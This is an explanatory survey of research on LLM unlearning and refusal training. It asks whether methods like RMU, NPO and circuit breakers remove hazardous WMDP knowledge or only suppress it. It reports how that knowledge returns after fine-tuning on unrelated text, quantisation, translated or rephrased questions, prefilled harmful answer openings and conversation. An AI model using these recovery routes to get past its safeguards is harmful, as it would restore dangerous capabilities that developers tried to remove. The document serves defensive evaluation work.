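Training on the forget set is also a flawed test because it can teach the model the answers it is supposed to have lost. A laboratory that treats soil with acid has to check that the acid contains no cadmium. Deeb and Roger designed their test around the equivalent check.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that the true year had been 1949 and that the developer had trained and then unlearned the model in that world. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should not differ between the two worlds, apart from the effects of chance. In symbols,

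I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. Nobody can calculate this for a full-sized model, so the test approximates it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that no one could guess from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and divide them into five groups of 157.
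2. Unlearn all five groups.
3. Fine-tune the treated model on four of the groups, using 628 questions with their correct answers.
4. Ask about the fifth group.

The fine-tuning gives the model no information about the fifth group, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold answers. If the model now answers those questions correctly, the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. The *recovery rate* is the treated model's accuracy on the fifth group after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

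Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tried training on wrong answers, RMU, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They tested these methods on three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Even when they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered most of the years.

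The recovery rate does not adjust for lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%. The margin over guessing is then about four-fifths of the original model's, which still supports the conclusion that most of the knowledge remained.

A failure to recover anything would be weaker evidence. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not release the others. To check how well the test works when only some facts are hidden, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then changed only the second half to hide some birthdays but not others, so the hidden facts had to still be in the first half. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the test quickly raised it to 83%.

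The test also requires knowledge that can be split into independent facts, so that a model can be taught some and examined on the rest. The ability to write code can't be split this way. Deeb and Roger therefore removed skill-based questions from WMDP, so the test leaves out part of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

### The trouble with invented facts

Deeb and Roger had to correct one of their results. Their fourth body of knowledge consisted of random names and birth years, which they taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. In the first version of the paper, the test recovered these facts too. After a peer reviewer asked about repeated names, they found that some people appeared in the data more than once with different birthdays.

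The recovery rate on the repaired data was below 35% for both gradient difference and training on wrong answers. A control model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning. Those two methods had therefore left little or no knowledge to recover. The recovery rate for RMU was still high, so even invented facts were not always removed. The findings for knowledge from pretraining did not change.

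This matters because researchers often study unlearning with invented facts. They then know exactly what the model learned and when, and can train a comparison model that never learned it with little extra compute. But the corrected result suggests that such studies can make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge acquired in pretraining, the source of most hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger had only one invented dataset, but later work is consistent with their result. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) describes tests on two models that handle both images and text. Knowledge from fine-tuning dropped sharply during the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly.

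The cause is less clear. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* raises another possibility, that invented facts are isolated, so a method can remove them without disturbing much else. Mixing invented facts into pretraining could help separate the two explanations.

Yang and Yeung worked with invented facts too, so knowledge was probably easier to remove from their models than it would be from a real one. Their warnings about output tests should still hold, since a test that misses retained knowledge in an easy case is unlikely to do better in a hard one. They also found that on TOFU, a widely used set of questions about invented authors, a model that had never seen those authors could still partly predict the answers from the style of the material. Some of what looks like leftover knowledge on such a test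 may therefore be good guessing.

### How much of the removal lasts

To measure how well unlearning survives ordinary fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues use a *kept share*:

kept share = (original score − score after fine-tuning) ÷ (original score − score just after unlearning).

A kept share of 100% means the whole reduction lasted, and 0% means the score returned to its original level. For example, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 from 83.2% to 44.1%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 78.3%. The kept share is 4.9 ÷ 39.1, or about 13%. The researchers had removed the life-science material from the general instructions used for fine-tuning, so this text is very unlikely to have retaught the model the biology.

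The same calculation works for soil. For cadmium in limed soil at Jiangxi, the share kept after 12 years is 3 ÷ 55, or about 5%, though the early figure of 55 came from the indoor test.

The kept share is informative only alongside the final score, because it can be high even when a model has lost little knowledge. Negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, lowered the same Qwen3.5 score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and the score was 76.0% after fine-tuning. The kept share was therefore 106%, although the model still knew most of the biology. The kept share also depends on the fine-tuning data. A model whose score stays low after training on ordinary instruction data may score higher after training on virology papers.

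### Looking inside the model

Several studies from 2026 examine a model's internal signals, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that a simple linear calculation on these signals could still extract information about the data the model was meant to forget. They define *residual knowledge* as information about that data that is present in the signals both before and after unlearning. Models with more residual knowledge were more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the data, which is some evidence that the measure captures something real.

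If a linear calculation fails to find knowledge, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. Deeb and Roger point out that these calculations do poorly on models treated with RMU, yet people can still extract the knowledge with carefully built prompts. The calculations may miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but doesn't show up in the signals being tested.

An internal measure can also become unreliable once developers train against it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduces a score for how readily knowledge inside a model can reach its output. Most unlearned models, including ones that had passed the standard checks, scored well above models trained only on the retain set. The researchers then trained models to lower the score. This lowered the score without removing the knowledge, and later attacks recovered more of it than before.

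Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, went further and tried to restore the missing signals. They tested image classifiers, which are simpler to check than language models. In one experiment, the model had to forget birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits internal signals into separate features, to find the features that marked birds in the original model. They then put those features back into the unlearned model, with the difference between the two models magnified tenfold, and checked whether it recognised birds again.

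In a test of 12 methods for removing a model's ability to recognise birds, most left a model that could go from recognising almost no birds to recognising nearly all of them. One method that reset some of the layers stayed at 0% accuracy throughout. Another method was to retrain the model without any bird pictures, but accuracy still rose from 0% to as much as 99.6%. Only a model trained from scratch can serve as a clean reference, because this retraining started from a model already pretrained on a huge collection of images, so the general features of birds were still available.

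The bird features came from the original model, so recognition returned partly because the researchers had supplied the missing signal. This shows that the remaining layers could still use the signal, but not that the unlearned model could have produced it unaided. Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models, where attacks that directly adjust the numerical form of the input can draw out facts the model never learned. Jang and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of model, and that sparse autoencoders can find apparent features even in a network with random weights.

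The closest equivalent to a hot-acid test so far uses networks that learn logical clauses and are simple enough for researchers to read each clause from the weights. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), erasing a clause often left the weights close to their old values. Training on unrelated clauses then tended to move the weights back toward those values along the same path.

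## What do refusal training and unlearning change inside a model?

To judge whether a method could remove knowledge, it helps to know what its objective (the score that training tries to improve) measures and which weights it can change. Most methods in common use measure the model's output, and a few measure its internal signals, but none measures what knowledge remains in the weights.

### Filters around the model

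A filter on questions or answers changes no weights at all. Neither does one that works on the model's scores. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every candidate for the next token a score. Ren and colleagues describe a method that trains a small assistant model to know the forget set and to give roughly equal scores on everything else. The system then computes

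adjusted score = main model's score − α × assistant's score,

where α sets the strength. When both models favour the same hazardous token, the subtraction pushes it down the ranking. On other text it changes little. Fukushima Prefecture's testing of rice bags did a similar job, since it kept contaminated rice out of the shops and left the caesium in the fields.

### Refusal training and the start of the answer

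Refusal training changes the model's weights. A developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and often adds reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. In both steps, the training signal depends only on the text of the answer.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that refusal training only has to make a model more likely to open its answer with a refusal. The researchers put 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with refusal training, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no such training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%.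 The base model had already learned in pretraining that text opening with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

Qi and colleagues then compared the token-by-token predictions of trained and base models on the same harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

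Both training steps allow this shortcut. People who write training examples don't normally begin to explain a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so there is little left to penalise.

### The wrapper finding

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, published a year earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had looked for the same kind of shortcut inside the model. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters an existing capability and usually adds a thin "wrapper" around it. If *f* is the capability and *g* the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)) for an input *x*.

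In one of their tasks, a model that could count one letter in a string had to learn to count another. If the researchers arranged the training strings so that the second count always differed from the first by a fixed number, the model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding that number. Across their experiments, deleting a few weights or neurons often brought the old behaviour back.

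This evidence came from small models on artificial tasks, some with a shortcut planted on purpose, and from a check on a model trained on simple children's stories. Later work on larger models mostly agrees with it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied internal signals from the true case into the false one, one position and layer at a time, and recorded where this changed the model's judgement of whether the statement was true. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps of where facts are held were almost identical before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant (correlations of 0.98 to 0.998). The internal direction associated with refusal did change. Post-training also created some new representations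 of knowledge, so the wrapper picture is incomplete. The facts tested were harmless, but there is no obvious reason why refusal training would treat hazardous facts differently.

Research on toxic language has produced similar findings. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, summarise earlier evidence that preference training leaves in place the components that promote toxic text and bypasses them through many small changes. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found part of that earlier account incomplete, because the account attributed the whole effect to damping a few components. The 2024 paper still describes the wider literature as showing that safety fine-tuning makes small, targeted changes and leaves most capabilities intact.

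Refusal training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues extended its effect further into the answer by training models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard preference training, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens. However, "deeper" here means later in the answer, and the training objective still measures how likely the model is to produce unsafe text.

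Once a model reliably declines hazardous requests, forgetting the answers would not improve its training score. Refusal training may even favour keeping some of the knowledge, because the model has to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that such training sorts the internal signals for safe and unsafe requests into separate clusters. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested partly written answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal signals at that marker separated harmful from harmless text more clearly when the marker came later in the answer.

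### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the forget set by minimising

L = average over the forget set of log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to text *y* after prompt *x*. Developers usually add a retain term, as in gradient difference.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows why gradient ascent fails in practice to undo training on the forget set, even though it is plausible that training in reverse would move the weights back towards where they would have been without it. The method lowers the logarithm of the text's probability, which has no lower limit. Each thousandfold fall in probability lowers the objective by the same 6.9, even if the text was already almost impossible, so training keeps pushing the weights long after the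 model has stopped producing the text. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a simple classifier the weights keep moving away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

They saw the same overshoot on TOFU's invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, it came closest to a retrained model at the sixth step, and then its performance collapsed. Stopping at the best step might come close to removal, at least judging by outputs, but that step varied between cases without a clear pattern.

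The objective also treats all the words in a sentence alike. If the model has to forget that an author was born in 1988, gradient ascent lowers the probability of "The author of" and "was born in" along with the date. Ren and colleagues argue that the model learns something closer to a rule to make more errors when this text appears.

In models trained on TOFU, the internal signals for authors the model had kept and for authors it had never seen still lay close together after unlearning, while the signals for "forgotten" authors formed a cluster far away. If the model had lost the material, it should have handled it like material it had never seen. When researchers put a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question, the model did worse on the ordinary one too. Both results suggest that the forget text was working as a trigger.

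### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to stop the overshoot. It minimises

L = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (π/π₀)^β),

where π is the current probability of the text, π₀ is its probability in the original model, and β is a setting. This objective can't fall below zero. Its push on the weights is the push of gradient ascent multiplied by

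W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

At the start, π equals π₀, so W is 1 and NPO and gradient ascent make equally strong updates. With β set to 1, W falls to about 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. With β at 0.1, W falls only to 0.89 and 0.77. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

NPO is much more stable than gradient ascent. When the task was to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain term came statistically close to a retrained model while keeping the model useful. It gave fluent wrong answers where gradient ascent tended to produce gibberish. This is real progress if unlearning is defined as behaving like a retrained model.

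NPO changes the weights less as the text it targets becomes less probable, whatever the reason. This is a drawback for removal, because a model that has learned to withhold a fact it still holds nearly satisfies the objective, so further training changes its weights little. This may partly explain why NPO lowered Qwen3.5's biology score so little in the test by Jin and colleagues.

### RMU

RMU treats the internal signal at a layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. It picks one layer and minimises

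L = average over the forget set of ‖h(*x*) − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h(*x*) − h₀(*x*)‖².

Here h(*x*) is the signal at that layer in the model under treatment, and h₀(*x*) is the same signal in the original model. The vector u points in a random direction, fixed before training starts, and c sets its length. The double bars measure distance. The first term pushes every signal on forget text towards a single meaningless point. The second keeps signals on retain text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough, which leaves the rest of the weights unchanged.

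A toy model with two-number signals shows what this objective does and doesn't require. The model should forget "The safe's code is 7" and keep "The sky is blue". The first number is evidence for "7" and the second is evidence for "blue". The output stage produces the word with the larger number, or neither word if both numbers are negative. An earlier layer, which RMU does not change, holds both associations. The layer that RMU changes initially passes signals on unchanged. The target c·u is (−6, −8).

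| | "The safe's code is …" | "The sky is …" |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the earlier layer, before and after RMU | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Signal from the chosen layer, before RMU | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Signal from the chosen layer, after RMU | (−6, −8) | (0, 2) |

Before treatment, the forget term is 8² + 8² = 128. Training can bring it to zero by making the chosen layer turn (*a*, *b*) into (−3*a*, −4*a* + *b*). This leaves the signal for the sky unchanged, so the retain term is also zero. The loss is now at its minimum, and the model no longer gives the code. But the earlier layer still turns "The safe's code is" into evidence for "7", so putting back the original version of the chosen layer would restore the answer.

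Now suppose someone erased the code from the earlier layer, so that the prompt produced (0, 0), and left the chosen layer unchanged. The forget term would be 6² + 8² = 100, far worse than after rerouting. Further changes to the chosen layer could bring the term to zero too, but the model without the code would then only match the rerouted model's score, never beat it.

In a real model, knowledge is spread over many layers, possibly including the three that RMU changes, so training may overwrite some of it. The toy example shows only that training can meet the objective without erasing any knowledge.

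An experiment with real models supports the same point. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a variant whose target was the original signal plus a fixed random vector. If a model met this target exactly, subtracting that vector would recover the whole original signal. Yet the WMDP score of the open-weight model Zephyr-7B fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Dang and colleagues suggest that a random vector adds enough noise to the signal to obscure the model's access to the knowledge. When they replaced the random vector with one associated with truthful answers, the WMDP score still fell, to 28.2%, and the model's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. *TULIP* (2026) likewise describes RMU as reducing the "accessibility" of knowledge.

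Li and colleagues argued that their method did more than hide information. They treated a model with an early version of the method, which had a different target, and found that linear calculations on the model's internal signals picked the right WMDP answers only slightly more often than chance at every layer. But the layers before the edited ones have unchanged weights and receive the same text, so their signals are the same as before treatment. The near-chance results at those layers therefore can't show that the method removed anything.

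A better argument for RMU concerns the layers after the edit. If the toy example had a second safe with the code 9, and RMU sent both prompts to (−6, −8), no later layer could tell which code belongs to which safe. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) prove a version of this for RMU applied at the final layer. They show that as RMU's forget term approaches zero, the signals on forget text carry less and less information about the next token. This removes the information from the signal, but it depends on the signals reaching the target. Ren and colleagues report that in deeper layers they often don't, because signals there are longer than the target vector, though scaling the target to match can fix this.

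### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking grew out of RMU and doesn't need a random target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model so that its signals on harmful text point in a new direction, at right angles to the old one. The rerouting term is

L = max(0, cos(h₀(*x*), h(*x*))),

where the cosine is 1 if the old and new signals point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A retain term like RMU's holds other signals in place. Training begins with all the weight on rerouting and moves gradually to an equal balance.

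For models that already refuse, the researchers delete the harmful requests from the training data and keep the harmful answers. Otherwise the model would refuse, and the signals they want to reroute would never appear. Deleting the requests also makes the method act in the middle of an answer, where refusal training is weakest. When attackers supplied the start of a harmful answer, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 84.9% of requests before circuit breaking and 3.3% after it. Across all the attacks tested, the average compliance rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on general benchmarks.

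Zou and colleagues describe this as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output, whatever the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the aim more precisely as scrambling the signals until no linearly encoded information about the harmful text is left. But the objective can be met without removing that information. For example, rotating the signal (3, 4) by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3). The cosine between the two is zero, so the loss is at its minimum, but reversing the rotation recovers the original signal exactly. Longer signals can be rotated the same way, by taking their numbers in pairs. Training is unlikely to find such a rotation, but the objective allows it.

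The method also freezes the original weights and trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights whose effect is added to that of the originals. Removing the adapters restores the original model, and Ren and colleagues conclude that a method built this way cannot truly erase what the base model learned.

### Scoring the information itself

Shkabrii and colleagues propose a method, PINT, whose objective a model cannot meet just by rotating its signals. PINT measures how strongly the model's final-layer signals depend on the next token in the forget set, and trains the model to reduce that dependence. Its measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), is zero exactly when the signals carry no information about the next token. Rotation does not help because a rotated signal predicts the next token as well as the original does.

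They also prove a limit on how much forgotten text the model can still reproduce:

accuracy on forget text − accuracy from guessing ≤ C × √HSIC.

C depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change when its signals change slightly. C could in principle grow as HSIC shrinks, but in the experiments it never grew enough to cancel the gain.

The researchers also tested for traces that don't appear in answers. They added random noise to some training examples and, after unlearning, checked whether that noise still correlated with the model's gradients, which describe how its error responds to small changes. Of the methods they compared, only PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping the model almost as useful as before. Passing this test is better evidence of removal than a low score on questions, but the test detects traces of particular training examples, not hazardous knowledge as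 such. PINT's objective also measures only the final layer, so in the toy model, a last layer that dropped the code would satisfy it even if the earlier layer kept the association.

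## What brings suppressed knowledge back?

Acid, air or flooding can release metal that a soil treatment had bound. Similarly, further training, compression and new ways of asking a question can bring back suppressed knowledge in a language model. All three happen routinely as companies adapt models to their own work, compress them to run on cheaper hardware and put them into long conversations with users. Further training brings back the most knowledge, even when the training text is unrelated to it.

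### Further training on ordinary text

Jin and colleagues applied nine unlearning methods to three open-weight models, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. They then trained the treated models on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, which excluded the life-science material. They dropped any method that had more than halved a model's score on any of four general tests. Gradient ascent failed this check in all six combinations of model and subject, and four to seven methods remained in each.

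RMU, NPO, SimNPO and PDU passed in every setting. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and PDU flattens the model's predictions on the forget set while limiting the damage elsewhere. The table gives their WMDP scores in per cent, before and after the instruction training.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | |
| Untreated model | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
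| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| PDU | 47.8 → 81.8 | 54.8 → 82.7 | 69.4 → 78.5 |
| NPO | 76.4 → 76.0 | 76.9 → 77.6 | 65.0 → 67.8 |
| SimNPO | 76.4 → 77.5 | 74.6 → 75.6 | 64.3 → 66.9 |
| **Cybersecurity** | | | |
| Untreated model | 57.6 → 55.3 | 58.9 → 59.1 | 50.8 → 51.1 |
| RMU | 27.5 → 40.6 | 35.7 → 51.2 | 26.8 → 35.7 |
| PDU | 42.4 → 45.5 | 27.8 → 40.1 | 25.1 → 35.5 |
| NPO | 41.9 → 49.4 | 41.4 → 50.6 | 44.1 → 46.5 |
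| SimNPO | 42.5 → 52.5 | 47.5 → 52.1 | 26.8 → 38.0 |

The untreated models' scores moved by about one point at most, so they learned almost no biology from the instruction data, and the treated models must have held the knowledge all along. RMU's kept share for biology was about 13% on Qwen3.5, 3% on Intern-S2 and 36% on Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, gradient difference had the lowest starting score of any usable method, 28.6%, but ended at 77.4%, almost level with the untreated model.

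The methods that looked weakest at first sometimes led to lower biology scores in the end. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, NPO and SimNPO initially lowered the biology score by less than ten points, but after the instruction training, the models treated with them scored lower on biology than those treated with RMU. The NPO and SimNPO models also scored four to five points lower than the untreated models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so some of their lasting loss in biology may be general damage.

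More of the suppression lasted in cybersecurity. About 56% of RMU's reduction remained on Qwen3.5, and about 60% of PDU's remained on the other two models. The reason isn't clear, but it probably isn't a lack of computing text in the training data, because Jin and colleagues filtered out only life-science material.

Cybersecurity knowledge can also return after unlearning. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned two smaller models for 1,000 steps on OpenWebText, a general web-page collection. RMU had lowered the cybersecurity score of one of them, Zephyr-7B, from 42.0% to 10.6%, which is below chance because the model often gave no answer. Fine-tuning raised the score to 41.1%. They tested two unlearning methods on both models for biology and cybersecurity, and in all eight cases the final score was at most one point below the score before unlearning. General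 web pages contain some biology and computing, so the filtered data that Jin and colleagues used gives cleaner evidence about biology. Doshi and Stickland's result still shows that a model can recover the knowledge without training on specialist text.

Changing the weights more can make suppressed knowledge harder to recover, but it tends to damage the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues tested six methods on single requests to forget, then retrained the models on the forgotten text itself, which is a much more direct way to restore the knowledge. Accuracy on that text returned to between 75.5% and 78.9% for every method, compared with 78.9% originally. After a hundred successive requests and larger weight changes, the model treated with NPO recovered only to 57.0%, but its accuracy on the data it should have kept was then 45.6%, compared with 65.5% originally. In their experiments on ordinary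 text and code, every model that stayed well below its original accuracy on the forgotten data had also lost accuracy on the data it should have kept.

### Why unrelated text restores knowledge

Fine-tuning can revive a forgotten fact even when the new text is on an unrelated topic. Hu, Kale and colleagues compared closely related, loosely related and unrelated text in their benchmark *BLUR* (2025), and concluded that related text revives forgotten facts more effectively. Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) that the sets differed in size, so the models trained for longer on some than on others. When they gave every set the same number of training steps and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For trivia about Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about wizards.

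They argue that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic. To test this, they made a model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and checked whether it could still give the authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions:

- questions about the same authors that did not ask for a name, such as where an author was born
- questions that asked for a full name in the usual wording, but about other authors

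They measured how alike two sentences are with

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one).

By this measure, the questions about other authors' names were closer to the forgotten questions (0.45) than the questions about the same authors were (0.23). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors' names brought back the forgotten names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors brought back none.

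All of these answers share an opening such as "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning suppressed this shared wording more than the names. Any text with the same wording can restore the opening, and the model then gives the name. They also found that refusal training was much easier to undo this way than unlearning.

The evidence is strong for TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform, and weaker elsewhere. On WMDP, the related and unrelated sets had similarity scores between 0.18 and 0.22. Latin filler scored 0.18 against the Harry Potter questions, so any two texts may score about that much.

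Shared wording is one case of a more general problem. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning a fact mostly damages what the fact shares with other facts. A model can stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing either the fact itself or the concept of a capital. In their example, unlearning Paris as the capital of France also unlearned Madrid as the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Later training on harmless text repairs the concept of a capital because predicting that text depends on it, and this also brings back the answer "Paris".

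They tested this with 50 unlearning runs on cybersecurity questions, each followed by the same retraining. They marked the point where the model's error on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining undid only the unlearning achieved after that point. This could explain why Deeb and Roger recovered so much, since they allowed the error to rise by 5%.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, give a different account. They say that training takes a shortcut by turning weights that had played no part in producing the answer into suppressors. The weights that produce the answer stay as they were, and a little further training upsets the balance between the two groups. The fact itself survives in both accounts, and the accounts are compatible because unlearning could damage shared concepts in some places and add suppressors in others.

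### Compression

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Users often compress a model to 4 bits per weight through quantisation, which rounds each weight to a nearby level, with only 16 levels available. Unlearning often makes a great many tiny changes to the weights, and rounding can cancel them. For example, if two neighbouring levels are 0.010 and 0.011, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.0102 to 0.0103, quantisation rounds it to 0.010 either way.

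In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) applied six existing unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then compressed the resulting models. They estimate that the narrowest gap between levels in Llama-3.1-8B is about 0.00084. The typical changes made by the unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller. The largest rebounds were in Qwen3-8B's cybersecurity score, which was 53.7% before unlearning. SimNPO lowered it to 27.0%, and compression raised it to 40.3%. With a variant of SimNPO that tries to avoid harming other abilities, compression raised the score from 33.3% to 44.3%.

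Most of the other rebounds were small. Across 36 combinations of method, model and WMDP subject, compression raised the score by five points or more in only four, and lowered it in six. This may be partly because rounding doesn't cancel every small change. When a weight is near the midpoint between two levels, a small change can shift its rounded value by a full level, so some of the effect of unlearning survives. But *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), cited by Sadhu and colleagues, reported recovery of up to 83% after compression to 4 bits. The risk evidently varies widely with the method and the material, so a developer who expects users to compress a model should test the compressed version too.

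### Rephrased questions and conversation

Changing the prompt does not change the model's weights, so any knowledge it recovers is available only in that exchange. Doshi and Stickland reworded WMDP questions, translated them, and added worked examples from other subjects before them. Their most striking result came from Llama-3-8B after treatment with a form of gradient ascent. The treated model scored 3.0% on biology, and translating the questions into Hindi raised this to 37.4%, compared with 71.0% for the original model.

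Most of that rise came from the model answering more often. It answered about 77% of the translated questions, up from about 5% of the originals. Its answers were right 59% of the time before translation and 49% after, both well above guessing. RMU held up better. Worked examples from elementary mathematics raised the RMU-treated Llama's biology score from 10.8% to 21.3%, but only because the model answered more often. About 30% of its answers were right with or without the examples, not much better than guessing.

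Follow-up questions can also bring suppressed knowledge back. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked treated models WMDP biology questions, then asked them to reconsider each answer without saying whether it was right. For Llama-3-8B treated with NPO and ordinary training on a retain set, accuracy rose from 25% to 53%. The untreated model scored 67% at first and slightly less after reconsidering.

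When the model was told which of its answers were wrong, accuracy reached about 71%. Each correction rules out one option, so the baseline for chance is higher than on the first attempt. A model guessing at random would get a quarter of the questions right at first, then another quarter by guessing among the three remaining options on the rest, for a total of 50%. Accuracy above 50% indicates retained knowledge.

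Conversation before the test question had a weaker effect. When Pan and Wang first asked the model several other questions and corrected its mistakes, its biology scores rose by about ten points at most. For one treated version of Llama, multiple-choice questions on sociology raised the score slightly more than those on biology. This fits the finding that form matters, although here the model was only reading the questions, not training on them.

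The treated models performed poorly in general. The NPO version that recovered to 53% scored only 30% on MMLU, compared with 57% for the original. Unlearning had therefore damaged its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject, and some of the recovery may have come from restoring that ability. The model still needed knowledge of biology to answer correctly, so that knowledge was in the weights, but it might not return so easily after a more careful treatment.

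The RMU version of Llama again hardly changed, staying at 27% when asked to reconsider. Pan and Wang suspect that it had become rigid, because it changed its answer only 18% of the time when told the answer was wrong, whereas the untreated model almost always did. A conversation about biology also cut the RMU model's MMLU score from 55% to 23%, which is about what guessing would give.

Results from Jin and colleagues support that suspicion. RMU holds up against reworded prompts and conversation, but the model's biology scores rebounded sharply after ordinary fine-tuning. A tester who only talked to the model would have missed this, just as a test on flooded soil would miss metal that is released only when the soil dries.

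People trying to recover suppressed knowledge have more ways to do so. Earlier work cited by Jin and colleagues found that later training routinely undoes the safeguards on open-weight models.

### Methods meant to make suppression last

Each explanation for the rebound suggests a remedy. If unlearning mainly suppresses a shared sentence form, a developer can vary the form, which Yoon and colleagues call *syntactic diversification*. They had another language model paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, which lowered their average similarity to the fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. Unlearning then suppressed the names about as much as the surrounding words. After 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning on name questions about other authors no longer brought back any names. The model also retained more of what it was meant to keep, because it needed fewer steps to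 forget.

The main test used Llama-2-7B and TOFU's facts about invented authors, which are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. The fine-tuning questions also kept their original wording, so they no longer resembled most of what the model had unlearned, which was paraphrased. Ordinary instruction data varies in form, and some of it might match the paraphrases.

Sondej and Yang's method, *collapse of irrelevant representations* (CIR), is designed to leave shared concepts unchanged. Training normally computes a layer's update by multiplying the signals entering the layer by the error signals that travel back from the output. CIR first subtracts from both signals the components common across the training texts, such as what "France" and "Spain" sentences share, and then computes the update from what is left.

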